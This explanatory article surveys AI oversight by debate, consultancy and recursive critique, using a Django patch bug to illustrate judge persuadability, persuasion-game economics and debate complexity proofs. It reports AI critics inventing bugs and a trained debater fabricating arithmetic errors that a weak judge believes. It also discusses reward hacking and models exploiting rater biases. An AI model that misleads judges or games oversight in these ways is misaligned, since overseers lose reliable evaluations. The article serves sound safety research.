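# Does AI oversight by debate and recursive critique depend on persuadable systems?

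## What are debate and recursive critique, and who in them must be convinced?

Debate and recursive critique are forms of scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI systems whose outputs the supervisor can't reliably check alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns the reward. In critique, one system looks for flaws in another system's answer and reports them to whoever is grading that answer. Critique is recursive when the critic was itself trained by people who had this kind of help.

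Debate and recursive critique are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the rating. Either way, training depends on the rater's judgment, so if the rater overlooks a certain kind of mistake, answers with that mistake score as well as correct ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned that this could teach a model to take advantage of people's biases, so that its answers please the rater while containing the same kinds of error again and again.

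A flaw doesn't have to be very clever to go unnoticed. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected patches that coding agents wrote for real open-source projects. One request was to make `isnull`, a database filter in the Python web framework Django, reject any value other than True or False. The agent's patch looks finished. It edits the right code, checks that the value is in `(True, False)`, and adds a test. But Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so 1 passes the check and the project's official test fails.

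Reviewers who see only the patch often miss errors like this, because the patch shows what the agent changed but not what it left out. Guo and colleagues gave a small reviewing model, Llama-3.1-8B, nine patches with real omissions, and it accepted all nine. GPT-4.1, working from patches alone, had a catch rate of 0.27. Training the coding agent on verdicts like these would often reward it for incomplete patches.

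### One round of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game between two debaters, whom they named Alice and Bob. Here is how a round might go with the Django patch as its subject (the exchange is invented, the bug is real):

1. Both debaters receive the question: does this patch make the filter reject every value other than True and False?
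2. Each states an answer. Alice answers yes, Bob no.
3. They argue in turn. Alice points to the new check and the new test. Bob replies that 1 equals True in Python, so the integer 1 gets through.
4. They rebut. Alice: anyone who passes 1 obviously means True, so no harm done. Bob: the request was to reject non-booleans, and 1 is an integer.
5. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
6. The verdict becomes a reward, and what one debater gains the other loses.

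At step 1 the judge would have had to know the code and think of the odd case unprompted. By step 5 the dispute is only about whether 1 equals True and whether that matters, and anyone can settle the first question by typing one line into Python. Debate is designed to narrow disputes in this way. The full justification for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows a single path through it, with each side steering towards whatever the other can least defend. For this to favour the truth, it must be true that, in Irving and colleagues' words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, though they also offer an argument from complexity theory about how far ideal debaters could extend what a limited judge can decide.

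Researchers have turned verdicts into rewards in several ways. In the original game each debater simply maximises its probability of winning. At the AI company Anthropic, as the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the judge was a language model, and a debater's main reward was the judge's raw score for that debater's answer minus its raw score for the opposing answer. If those scores are *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub>, debater A gets *z*<sub>A</sub> − *z*<sub>B</sub> and debater B gets the same number with the sign flipped. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled a judge model eight times on each debate. Alice's reward *r* was the share of votes for Alice, and Bob got 1 − *r*, so a six-to-two verdict paid 0.75 and 0.25. (Penalties for bad formatting or excess length came on top.)

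The debaters' roles also vary. Anthropic assigned each debater one side of a two-choice question. In the Google DeepMind experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one debater, Alice, wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, wrote a critique of it. A debater in Bob's role is called a critic. In some runs, Alice added a rebuttal. In both projects, the two debaters were the same model given different prompts.

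The debate is meant to shape the system during training. Irving and colleagues note that a deployed system can stop after step 2 and just give its answer, so a user may never see a debate.

### Consultancy

Researchers test what the opponent contributes by removing it. In this setup, called consultancy, one system argues for one answer unopposed. For the Django patch, the judge would hear Alice's argument about the new check and the new test, but the number 1 would not come up unless the judge thought to ask about integers.

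That leaves the judge with a lot of work. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, described a study in which people played every role. The debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies, mainly because a judge alone with a biased consultant has to keep asking questions to make sure nothing important is missing.

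Consultancy can be an unfairly weak comparison, though. If the experimenter makes the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen, debate may look good only because consultancy does so badly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore used open consultancy, where the system produces its own answer and then argues for it. Their debates add a critic who may agree or disagree with that answer. They found that even open consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the answer they were shown, whether it was right or wrong.

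### Recursive reward modelling, and critique of a single answer

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a judge get help from systems trained in earlier rounds of the same process, instead of from an opponent. In plain reward modelling, a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. The recursive version repeats this, starting with an agent *A*<sub>1</sub> trained on a task that a person can judge unaided. In each later step *k*, agent *A*<sub>*k*−1</sub> helps the person judge the work of agent *A*<sub>*k*</sub>.

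In the patch example, *A*<sub>1</sub> might learn to list awkward inputs for a given check, such as 1, 0 or an empty string. An engineer can grade such lists fairly quickly. *A*<sub>2</sub> learns to write patches, which the engineer grades using *A*<sub>1</sub>'s list. *A*<sub>2</sub> could then help evaluate an *A*<sub>3</sub> that rewrites whole subsystems. Leike and colleagues' own example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Its evaluator gets help from other agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop.

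The scheme works only if each helper's task is simpler than the task it helps with, and if evaluating is easier than doing. Leike and colleagues concede that the second condition can fail for yes-or-no questions. They propose asking for an explanation along with the answer, since judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is reasonable, but it depends on somebody being able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The help also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody in the chain ever tries an integer, the reward won't discourage a patch that lets integers through. And as *k* grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and trusts the helpers for the rest. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors at one level become larger ones at the next.

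The simplest form of help is a critique of one answer, which researchers have tried most directly. Saunders and colleagues split the process into three tasks: a model answers a question, the model writes a critique of the answer, and someone decides whether the critique is valid and helpful. The hope is that the last task is easy, because confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more with a model's critiques than without them.

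In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a model to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described the bugs, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the critic learned to write critiques that the reward model would score highly. The planted bugs gave the contractors something to check the critiques against, and they agreed with each other less when rating critiques of code without planted bugs. So the people whose ratings trained this critic often knew some of the bugs in advance, which an evaluator reviewing a new patch will not.

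The evaluator also can't accept everything the critic reports. McAleese and colleagues found that their critic sometimes invented bugs. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some of them. Together, the contractors and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Guo and colleagues' experiments with code patches show what happens without that filtering. They first removed one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewer exactly what was missing. Llama-3.1-8B then caught all of the omissions, up from 7%. Next, they gave reviewers of real patches a list of possible problems that nobody had verified. With this list, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches and 86% of the acceptable ones. The sample was small (32 patches, 21 of them acceptable), but the reviewer rejected most patches whether or not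 they were defective.

### Being argued with and being trained

In these schemes, the judge reads arguments and, if all goes well, reaches a better verdict because of them. The judge doesn't need any training for this. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, its parameters, the numbers that fix how a model behaves, stayed frozen throughout. The debaters, however, are trained. The judge's verdict is given as a number, and an algorithm adjusts the debaters' parameters to make whatever earned a high number more likely, without anyone having to reason with them.

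Take Bob's point about the integer 1. Alice may deny it to the end of the round. If the judge sides with Bob anyway, Alice's reward is low, and after enough rounds like this one, patches with that kind of hole become rarer. Alice has improved without conceding anything. (Alice does need to *understand* Bob's objection in order to answer it, which is a different thing from accepting it.)

Kenton and colleagues have fairly direct evidence that the reward shapes the players' behavior whatever their instructions. In one experiment, the prompt told Alice to give wrong final answers to mathematics problems. At first Alice complied, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"). Later in training, Alice ignored the prompt and solved the problems, and accuracy peaked near its usual level. In another comparison, one prompt asked Bob to be an honest broker who confirms correct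 solutions, and another asked for the strongest case against Alice. After training, Bob was adversarial and prone to nitpicking under both prompts.

Training did not correct everything, however. When the experimenters weakened the judge and told Bob to mislead it, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing him. Training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether the error Bob points out is real or invented. Kenton and colleagues also call these prompts a mild test, which seems right, since a line in a prompt is probably much easier to train away than a goal that a model acquired earlier in its training.

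The opposite problem arises if nothing moves the judge. If the judge accepts the Django patch whatever Bob says, a true report about the integer 1 earns Bob exactly as much as a complaint about variable names, so training doesn't favour the true report. A milder version of this may have occurred in practice. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train Bob to convince the judge of the truth about Alice's solutions. Progress was slow, even though Bob learned to classify the same kind of solutions accurately when that was the whole task. They suspect a stubborn judge or noisy feedback, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

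Some versions of debate also train the judge. Anthropic trained its judge alongside the debaters on questions with known answers, so the judge received arguments and was also trained on its errors. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their first experiment, reasoning that training it jointly with the debaters would require already knowing the answers the debate was meant to provide.

The table below lists what each participant has to respond to. Each participant is a role, and one system can hold several roles. For example, Kenton and colleagues' Alice and Bob share the same parameters, and in recursive reward modelling the agent trained at one step becomes the helper at the next.

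| Role | In the patch example | What it must respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Rules on whether the patch meets the request | Arguments. The point about 1 should change a wrong verdict; a false alarm should not change a right one |
| Debater | Alice defends the patch, Bob attacks it | The reward. The opponent's arguments need an answer, not agreement |
| Critic | Reports that 1 gets past the check | The reward for its critiques, and the actual contents of the patch |
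| Assisted evaluator | An engineer who grades patches with a critic or an earlier agent helping | The help, to the extent that it survives checking |
| System being trained | The agent that wrote the patch | The reward. It may never see the arguments behind the grade |

For the judge, "responding to arguments" has to include testing them. Elasky and colleagues compared five pairs of models and found that debate beat consultancy in three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic took part. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own verification in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed under consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those under debate. It treated the critic's objection as testimony and summarised it when it should have tested it. Five pairs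 is a small sample, and the weak critics and reduced checking occurred together, so it's hard to say how much each mattered.

### Why the debaters don't have to agree

Another family of methods is also called debate. In these, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and finally vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this kind of group discussion from debate before a judge. The difference matters for persuasion because every member of a discussion group is supposed to be open to the others' reasons, and a member that never revises contributes only its first answer.

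In Irving and colleagues' debate game, a debater who changes their answer loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are concerned with fully trained debaters, which they assume use the best available arguments from the start.

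A listener at Bowman's talk asked why debate couldn't work more like peer review, where authors argue for what they believe and reviewers don't have to oppose them. Bowman answered that this works for people because we're confident that someone who offers to argue for a claim believes it. He didn't want to assume the same of language models. He thought debate was closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

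So the design can tolerate debaters who never change their positions, provided the judge will. Irving and colleagues saw that this could be a problem with human judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob might have no argument that would change the judge's mind. They suggested remedies, including majority votes, better instructions and practice, and left it to experiments to settle the question. We can also ask which of the other roles in the table fail, and how, if the people or systems in them do not update on sound reasoning.

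## What does it mean for a judge to be persuadable in the right way?

The judge's verdict determines every reward in a debate, so it matters what persuades the judge. Courts have long had the same problem. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested language models as judges in legal disputes with an advocate on each side. They write that a bad judge may never change their view, however compelling the argument, or, at the other extreme, may always agree with whoever spoke last or with the most convincing advocate.

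Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases, 15 appeals on which the judges had split. With no agreed right answers to grade the models against, they looked at how verdicts varied with the quality of the advocates. Work on scalable oversight mostly assumes that a right answer exists, even if the judge can't find it alone. That allows a stricter standard, under which a judge is persuadable in the right way if they change their verdict in response to sound reasoning but not unsound reasoning.

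### Four judges and the rewards they give

Take Alice and Bob again, with two Django patches. One patch is defective, because it lets the integer 1 through, and Bob reports this. The other is complete, and Bob invents a bug in it. Before hearing anything, the judge thinks each patch is 70% likely to be complete. Alice's reward is the judge's final probability that the patch is complete, and Bob gets the remainder. Here is what four different judges would pay Alice (the numbers are invented):

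| Judge | Defective patch, real bug report | Complete patch, invented bug report | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 0.7 | 0.7 | Answers the judge already believes |
| Yields to any argument | 0 if Bob speaks last, 1 if Alice does | The same | Nothing except having the last word |
| Yields to style or authority | High if Alice sounds more expert, low if Bob does | The same | Sounding expert |
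| Follows soundness | Near 0 | Near 1 | Complete patches and real bug reports |

Alice learns to write complete patches only if they get a higher reward than defective ones, and only the judge whose verdicts depend on whether the arguments are sound rewards the two differently.

If the prior beliefs of a judge who never updates are right 85% of the time, the rewards will still favour the right answer that often. But the debaters contribute nothing to this, because the reward depends only on the answer and the judge's prior belief. A developer could drop the debate, train on the judge's first impression and get the same result with less work.

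*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) turns this kind of comparison into a measure called the agent score difference. A system argues for the true answer to a question, then for the false one. The measure is log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>, where *p*<sub>T</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the system argues for that. If *p*<sub>T</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>F</sub> is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, since they come from separate conversations.

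A judge who believes everything gives log 1 − log 1, which is zero, so the system gains nothing by telling the truth. Yet this judge can look excellent if we only count correct verdicts. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who always accepted its answer would have been over 90% accurate without providing any oversight.

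A judge who listens to AI systems can also give them less incentive to be truthful than one who ignores them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found this with consultancy in a small experiment with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, while debate gave systems more incentive than ignoring them did. They suspect that the back-and-forth with an unopposed consultant made this judge easier to manipulate.

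The judge who is swayed by style is probably the hardest of the four to recognise. True claims often come with specifics, like a line number or an input that fails, and these also make a speaker sound expert. So at the start of training this judge may reward the honest side more often than not. But invented specifics make a speaker sound just as expert, and the reward doesn't discourage them.

### Correction and misleading rates

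Real judges are mixtures of these types. They switch for good arguments and for bad ones, and what we want to know is whether the good switches outnumber the bad. Three quantities are enough to work this out:

- *a*, the initial accuracy, is the share of questions the judge gets right before hearing any argument.
- *c*, the correction rate, is the share of initially wrong judges who switch to the right answer.
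- *m*, the misleading rate, is the share of initially right judges who switch to a wrong one.

After the debate, the correct verdicts are those that were right and stayed right, *a*(1 − *m*), plus those that were wrong and changed, (1 − *a*)*c*. Subtracting the initial accuracy *a* gives

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *am*.

The debate therefore helps only if *c*/*m* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that the judge was right to begin with. These odds grow quickly as judges improve.

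Suppose *c* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.1, so the arguments are four times as likely to correct a wrong judge as to mislead a right one. A judge that starts with 50% accuracy on 1,000 questions then corrects 200 of its 500 wrong answers and abandons 50 of its 500 right ones. Its accuracy rises to 65%.

The same debate makes a judge who starts at 85% less accurate. It corrects 60 of the judge's 150 wrong answers but overturns 85 of the 850 right ones, so accuracy falls to 82.5%. This happens because the judge starts with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose, even though the arguments and the judge's response to them are no worse. The break-even point, above which debate lowers the judge's accuracy, is *c*/(*c* + *m*), or 80% here.

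The same identity appears in research on self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer with no opponent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived it and applied it to models of that time by asking them each question twice. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 Turbo abandoned only 3.2% of its right answers and fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to fix. Llama3-8B-Instruct abandoned 8.3% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it started with more wrong answers and fixed 44.9% of them.

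A judge can't solve this problem by becoming more open-minded in general. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors in its answers, the average share of wrong answers it corrected over three sets of questions rose from 29% to 49%, but the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones also rose, from 9% to 32%. Prompting it to be confident lowered both rates. Fine-tuning raised the first and lowered the second, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but prompting alone mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

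*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, applies the identity over repeated rounds. If *c* and *m* stay constant, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *m*) whatever its starting value. With the rates above, a judge who begins at 50% goes to 65%, then 72.5%, and on towards 80%, while one who begins at 85% falls towards 80%. The paper's predictions closely matched models' results over five rounds of self-correction. I expect a worse fit for debate, because those models saw only their latest answer each time, whereas a judge remembers the earlier arguments. Also, the questions a judge still gets wrong after three rounds are presumably the difficult ones.

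The rates also depend on the questions and on who is arguing, so a rate measured with honest, unskilled debaters may not hold after training has made the debaters better at winning. We need experiments to find out how large the rates are for actual human and AI judges.

### When refusing to update is rational

A judge who hears a strong argument and doesn't change their mind may be reasoning well. Alice's job is to defend the patch and to do so convincingly whether or not the patch is complete, so the judge learns almost nothing from a convincing defence alone. The judge can learn something from whether the defence survives Bob's rebuttal, provided that defences survive more often when the patch is complete.

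Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The judge takes the prior odds that the patch is complete and multiplies them by

P(defence survives | patch complete) / P(defence survives | patch defective).

Suppose the judge begins at even odds. If a defence survives 80% of the time for complete patches and 20% of the time for defective ones, the ratio is 4, so a surviving defence should move the judge to odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence, that the patch is complete. If Bob is so weak that defences of defective patches also survive 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%, however good Alice sounded. Consultancy is close to this second case because nobody is there to rebut the defence.

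The judge's prior belief also matters. Suppose the judge starts out 85% confident that the patch is complete, and this time Bob's rebuttal succeeds. That happens for 20% of complete patches and 80% of defective ones, so the odds fall by a factor of four, from about 5.7 to 1 to 1.4 to 1, which leaves the judge 59% confident. The judge has taken Bob's point seriously and should still rule for Alice. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no verdict would call this judge stubborn, but a reward based on the judge's probability would reflect the drop.

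This is the same arithmetic as the identity for accuracy. The ratio *c*/*m* measures how much likelier a judge is to switch when wrong than when right, so the urge to switch is evidence about whether the initial verdict was wrong. At *a* = 0.85 and a ratio of 4, about 59% of switches are mistakes, so a judge who knew these figures would do better to keep every initial verdict.

Knowing more should therefore make a judge harder to persuade. Suttle and Lillis drew their cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland partly for this reason. Language models appear to know American law best, so they might rely more on the advocates in Irish cases. That would be sensible, as long as their confidence about American law is justified.

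Bayes' rule also limits how far an advocate can expect to move a judge, because a Bayesian listener's expected belief after seeing evidence equals their prior belief, a fact used in *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012). In the example with even odds, the defence survives half the time and raises the judge's belief to 80%, and it fails half the time and lowers it to 20%, so the average stays at 50%. If Alice can reliably raise the judge's belief just by talking, the judge is making a mistake.

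### What economists know about interested advocates

Economists have studied listeners like this since before language models, in what they call persuasion games. In these games, informed parties who care about a decision choose what evidence to show the person making it. In the basic version, they can hide evidence but can't fake it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer has to wonder what the salesman left out.

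A shrewd buyer can deal with this alone by reasoning that a seller with good news would share it, and that silence therefore means bad news. The seller of the best furnace then has to show the evidence, the seller of the next best has to do the same so that the furnace isn't taken for a worse one, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between advocates may be unnecessary when the listener is this sophisticated and also knows the relevant variables and what the parties want.

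Most judges in a debate about a hard question won't be in that position, so Milgrom and Roberts's result about unsophisticated listeners is more useful. They found that competition alone doesn't generally help these listeners, but that it can reduce or even eliminate their need for prior knowledge and strategic suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) describe this condition as one where, whatever the truth is, some advocate wants the listener to know it.

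In theory, the Django debate meets this condition. If the integer 1 gets through, Bob wants the judge to know and can show it by running the code, and if nothing gets through, Alice wants the judge to know. The judge doesn't have to guess what Alice is hiding, because Bob will find it and point it out.

Advocates who merely compete may have no such incentive. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug has more than a 50% chance of working well. If neither firm reveals how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of customers. If both reveal it, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals it, that firm sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, so both stay silent and the customers learn nothing.

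This changes if each firm can publish results about the *other* firm's drug, since each would gladly do so. Debate resembles this version because Bob's whole task is to point out what's wrong with Alice's answer. But Bob needs to have the relevant evidence and understand it. Weak critics, like those in two of Elasky and colleagues' model pairs, can't supply what Alice leaves out.

In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study a Bayesian listener and advocates whose gains and losses cancel. Each advocate chooses what investigations to run, and they found that the listener typically learns the whole truth in every equilibrium. Either advocate could reveal everything, so neither will accept a worse outcome than full disclosure would give them. If the listener stays unsure, that uncertainty usually favours one side, and the other side gains by producing more evidence.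 The result fails when the advocates have a very limited choice of investigations. It also requires a listener whose beliefs the advocates can change, so it does not apply to a judge who never updates.

Other assumptions are easier to violate than they look:

- *Disclosure is cheap.* When it's costly, each advocate discloses less as others disclose more, and Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that adding advocates can then harm the listener, even if their interests are opposed. Penalties for long arguments might act as a small cost of this kind.
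- *The listener takes everything in.* Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no advocate can drown out another with useless messages. A person reading a long technical debate has limited time and attention, and a debater who is losing has every reason to use them up.
- *Evidence can't be faked.* Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, lets two opposed advocates misreport what they know, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The listener then gets only part of the information.

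The last of these matters most for AI debate, since a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one. But Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little provability is enough when the listener knows that the speakers want different things. In the patch example, Alice could hardly prove that no bad input exists, but she doesn't have to, as long as Bob can prove a bad input exists whenever there is one and the judge accepts Alice's claim if Bob offers no proof.

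The "unsophisticated" listener in this theory is naive only in that they don't think about what the advocates may be hiding; they still recognise proof. If debaters could present only verified facts, even a judge who yields to any argument would do fairly well, because there would be no false arguments. Once debaters can assert anything, that judge does badly, and an honest opponent can't help much.

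In the Django debate, Bob can prove that 1 gets through, but whether this matters depends on what the developers wanted. On that question, the judge has to decide which side has the better argument.

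## Do the proofs behind debate need a persuadable judge?

The proofs mostly don't need a persuadable judge. In the theory Irving and colleagues offered with their proposal, the judge is a short computer program with no opinions to change. Two perfect debaters narrow a large dispute to one small claim, the program checks that claim, and a fixed rule turns the result into a verdict. The judge never has to decide who made the better case overall.

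### What the debaters add to a weak judge

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge in this theory works in polynomial time, which means that its running time may grow like some fixed power of the question's length but can't double with every extra letter. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. The debaters extend its reach by supplying things that it couldn't have found for itself. Here is how this might look for the Django patch, with limits on the length of patches and inputs:

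| What the debaters supply | What the judge can then settle | Class of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does this particular input get past the filter? | P |
| Alice names an input | Is there any input that wrongly gets past? | NP |
| Alice writes a patch, Bob replies with an input | Is there a patch that no input breaks? | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for many moves | Can the first player force a win in a turn-limited game of Go? | PSPACE |

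NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, even if finding that evidence takes a very long time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be restated as a chain of choices: there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, ending in a condition the judge can check. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. Alice has a winning strategy if the statement is true, and Bob has one if it's false.

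"AI safety via debate" calls its PSPACE result an analogy, on the grounds that real AI systems are unlikely to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy is meant to show that a weak judge need not limit the system.

### One dispute, followed to the bottom

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version of it, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

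1. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. Bob challenges 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15.
4. Bob challenges 14–15. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is.
5. Bob challenges 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob.

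Alice could not avoid being caught, because if a total is wrong, either one of its halves is wrong or the halves don't add up to it, and the judge can check the addition. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. The number of steps also grows very slowly. The debate needs 100 splits to cover all numbers of up to 100 binary digits, whereas testing them one at a time would take more than 10<sup>30</sup> tests.

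### What the judge has to get right

The judge in this example could have begun the debate certain that there are seven primes below 16, and it would have made no difference. The proof only requires the judge to be right about the last question, whatever they believe about the first. The judge must apply the rule even when it gives a verdict they didn't expect, but they don't need to be persuaded about 15 first.

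Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds for a judge who can take in only a few statements at a time. They also imagine a dispute in advanced algebra where both sides agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. They expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logic in words they don't understand.

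The judge must be right about every question the debate could end on, because one mistake can decide the outcome. Many people mistake 91 for a prime, though it is 7 × 13. Suppose a judge makes this error but classifies every other number below 128 correctly. There are 31 primes in that range, but Alice can claim 32, count 91 as the extra one, and win. If she honestly says 31, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat her. The debate therefore produces the same wrong count, 32, that this judge would have reached by testing all 128 numbers.

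In the debate game, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, because otherwise the debate would have to cover every branch of the argument. People may also find this rule unnatural to apply. Irving and colleagues worry about a case where Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Alice should win, but the judge may still believe the powerful point and decide for Bob.

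### A judge who reads 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like.

Suppose the dispute is about the output of a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. This circuit has 2<sup>20</sup> gates, about a million. Alice says the output is 0 and Bob says it is 1.

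1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, which takes about a million bits.
2. Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes 20 bits, and then Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, which take 3 more.

Alice loses if she wrote the wrong value for the gate, for example 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0. She also loses if Bob points to the output gate and she wrote 1 there, since that concedes the dispute. Otherwise, Bob loses. The judge has inspected 23 bits. In general, the judge needs to inspect at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates. If the circuit were 1,000 gates deep, following the dispute down one gate at a time, as in the prime example, could take 1,001 bits.

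The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may depend on the question's length but not on its content. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems for which the judge needs O(log *n*) bits, where *n* is the length of the question. Doubling the question's length therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to this bound.

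The proof applies the circuit trick to the judge. The original debate ends with the judge running a polynomial-time check, which can be written as a circuit. Alice can write out what every gate would do and Bob can point to one error, so the judge only has to verify a single step. There isn't much room for improvement, because a judge needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question.

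This judge is almost immune to rhetoric because they never see the other million bits. But the general result depends on Alice being able to write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate, so everyone has to know exactly how the judge works. Nobody has a gate-by-gate description of a person, or a usable one of a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges as an open problem, and also leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

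### Putting human judgement into the proof

Most disputes about an AI system's work depend on human judgement at some point. Complexity theorists represent that judgement with an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers.

The black box helps explain why debate has two debaters. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted system can prove any true answer in PSPACE to a polynomial-time judge who asks it random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result doesn't carry over to computations that consult a black box. The debate theorem does carry over, so adding an opponent makes up for not being able to look inside human judgement.

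The 2018 theorem also made the unrealistic assumption that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so winning honestly might have required a brute-force search that no real model could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this problem for tasks where the AI system can write out its work in steps that a person with enough time could check in full. In its protocols, the honest side needs only slightly more time than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Under suitable conditions, the number of human judgements also stays constant, however long the work is.

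In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its methods. People might disagree about the flaw, so Alice states the probability that a human rater would see it, say 3/4. If Bob thinks this probability is wrong, he stops the debate and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

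Alice has to predict how the raters will answer these small questions, but she doesn't have to convince them of anything. Their answers define what counts as correct. Nobody asks the raters whether caffeine works, and they don't have to agree with each other.

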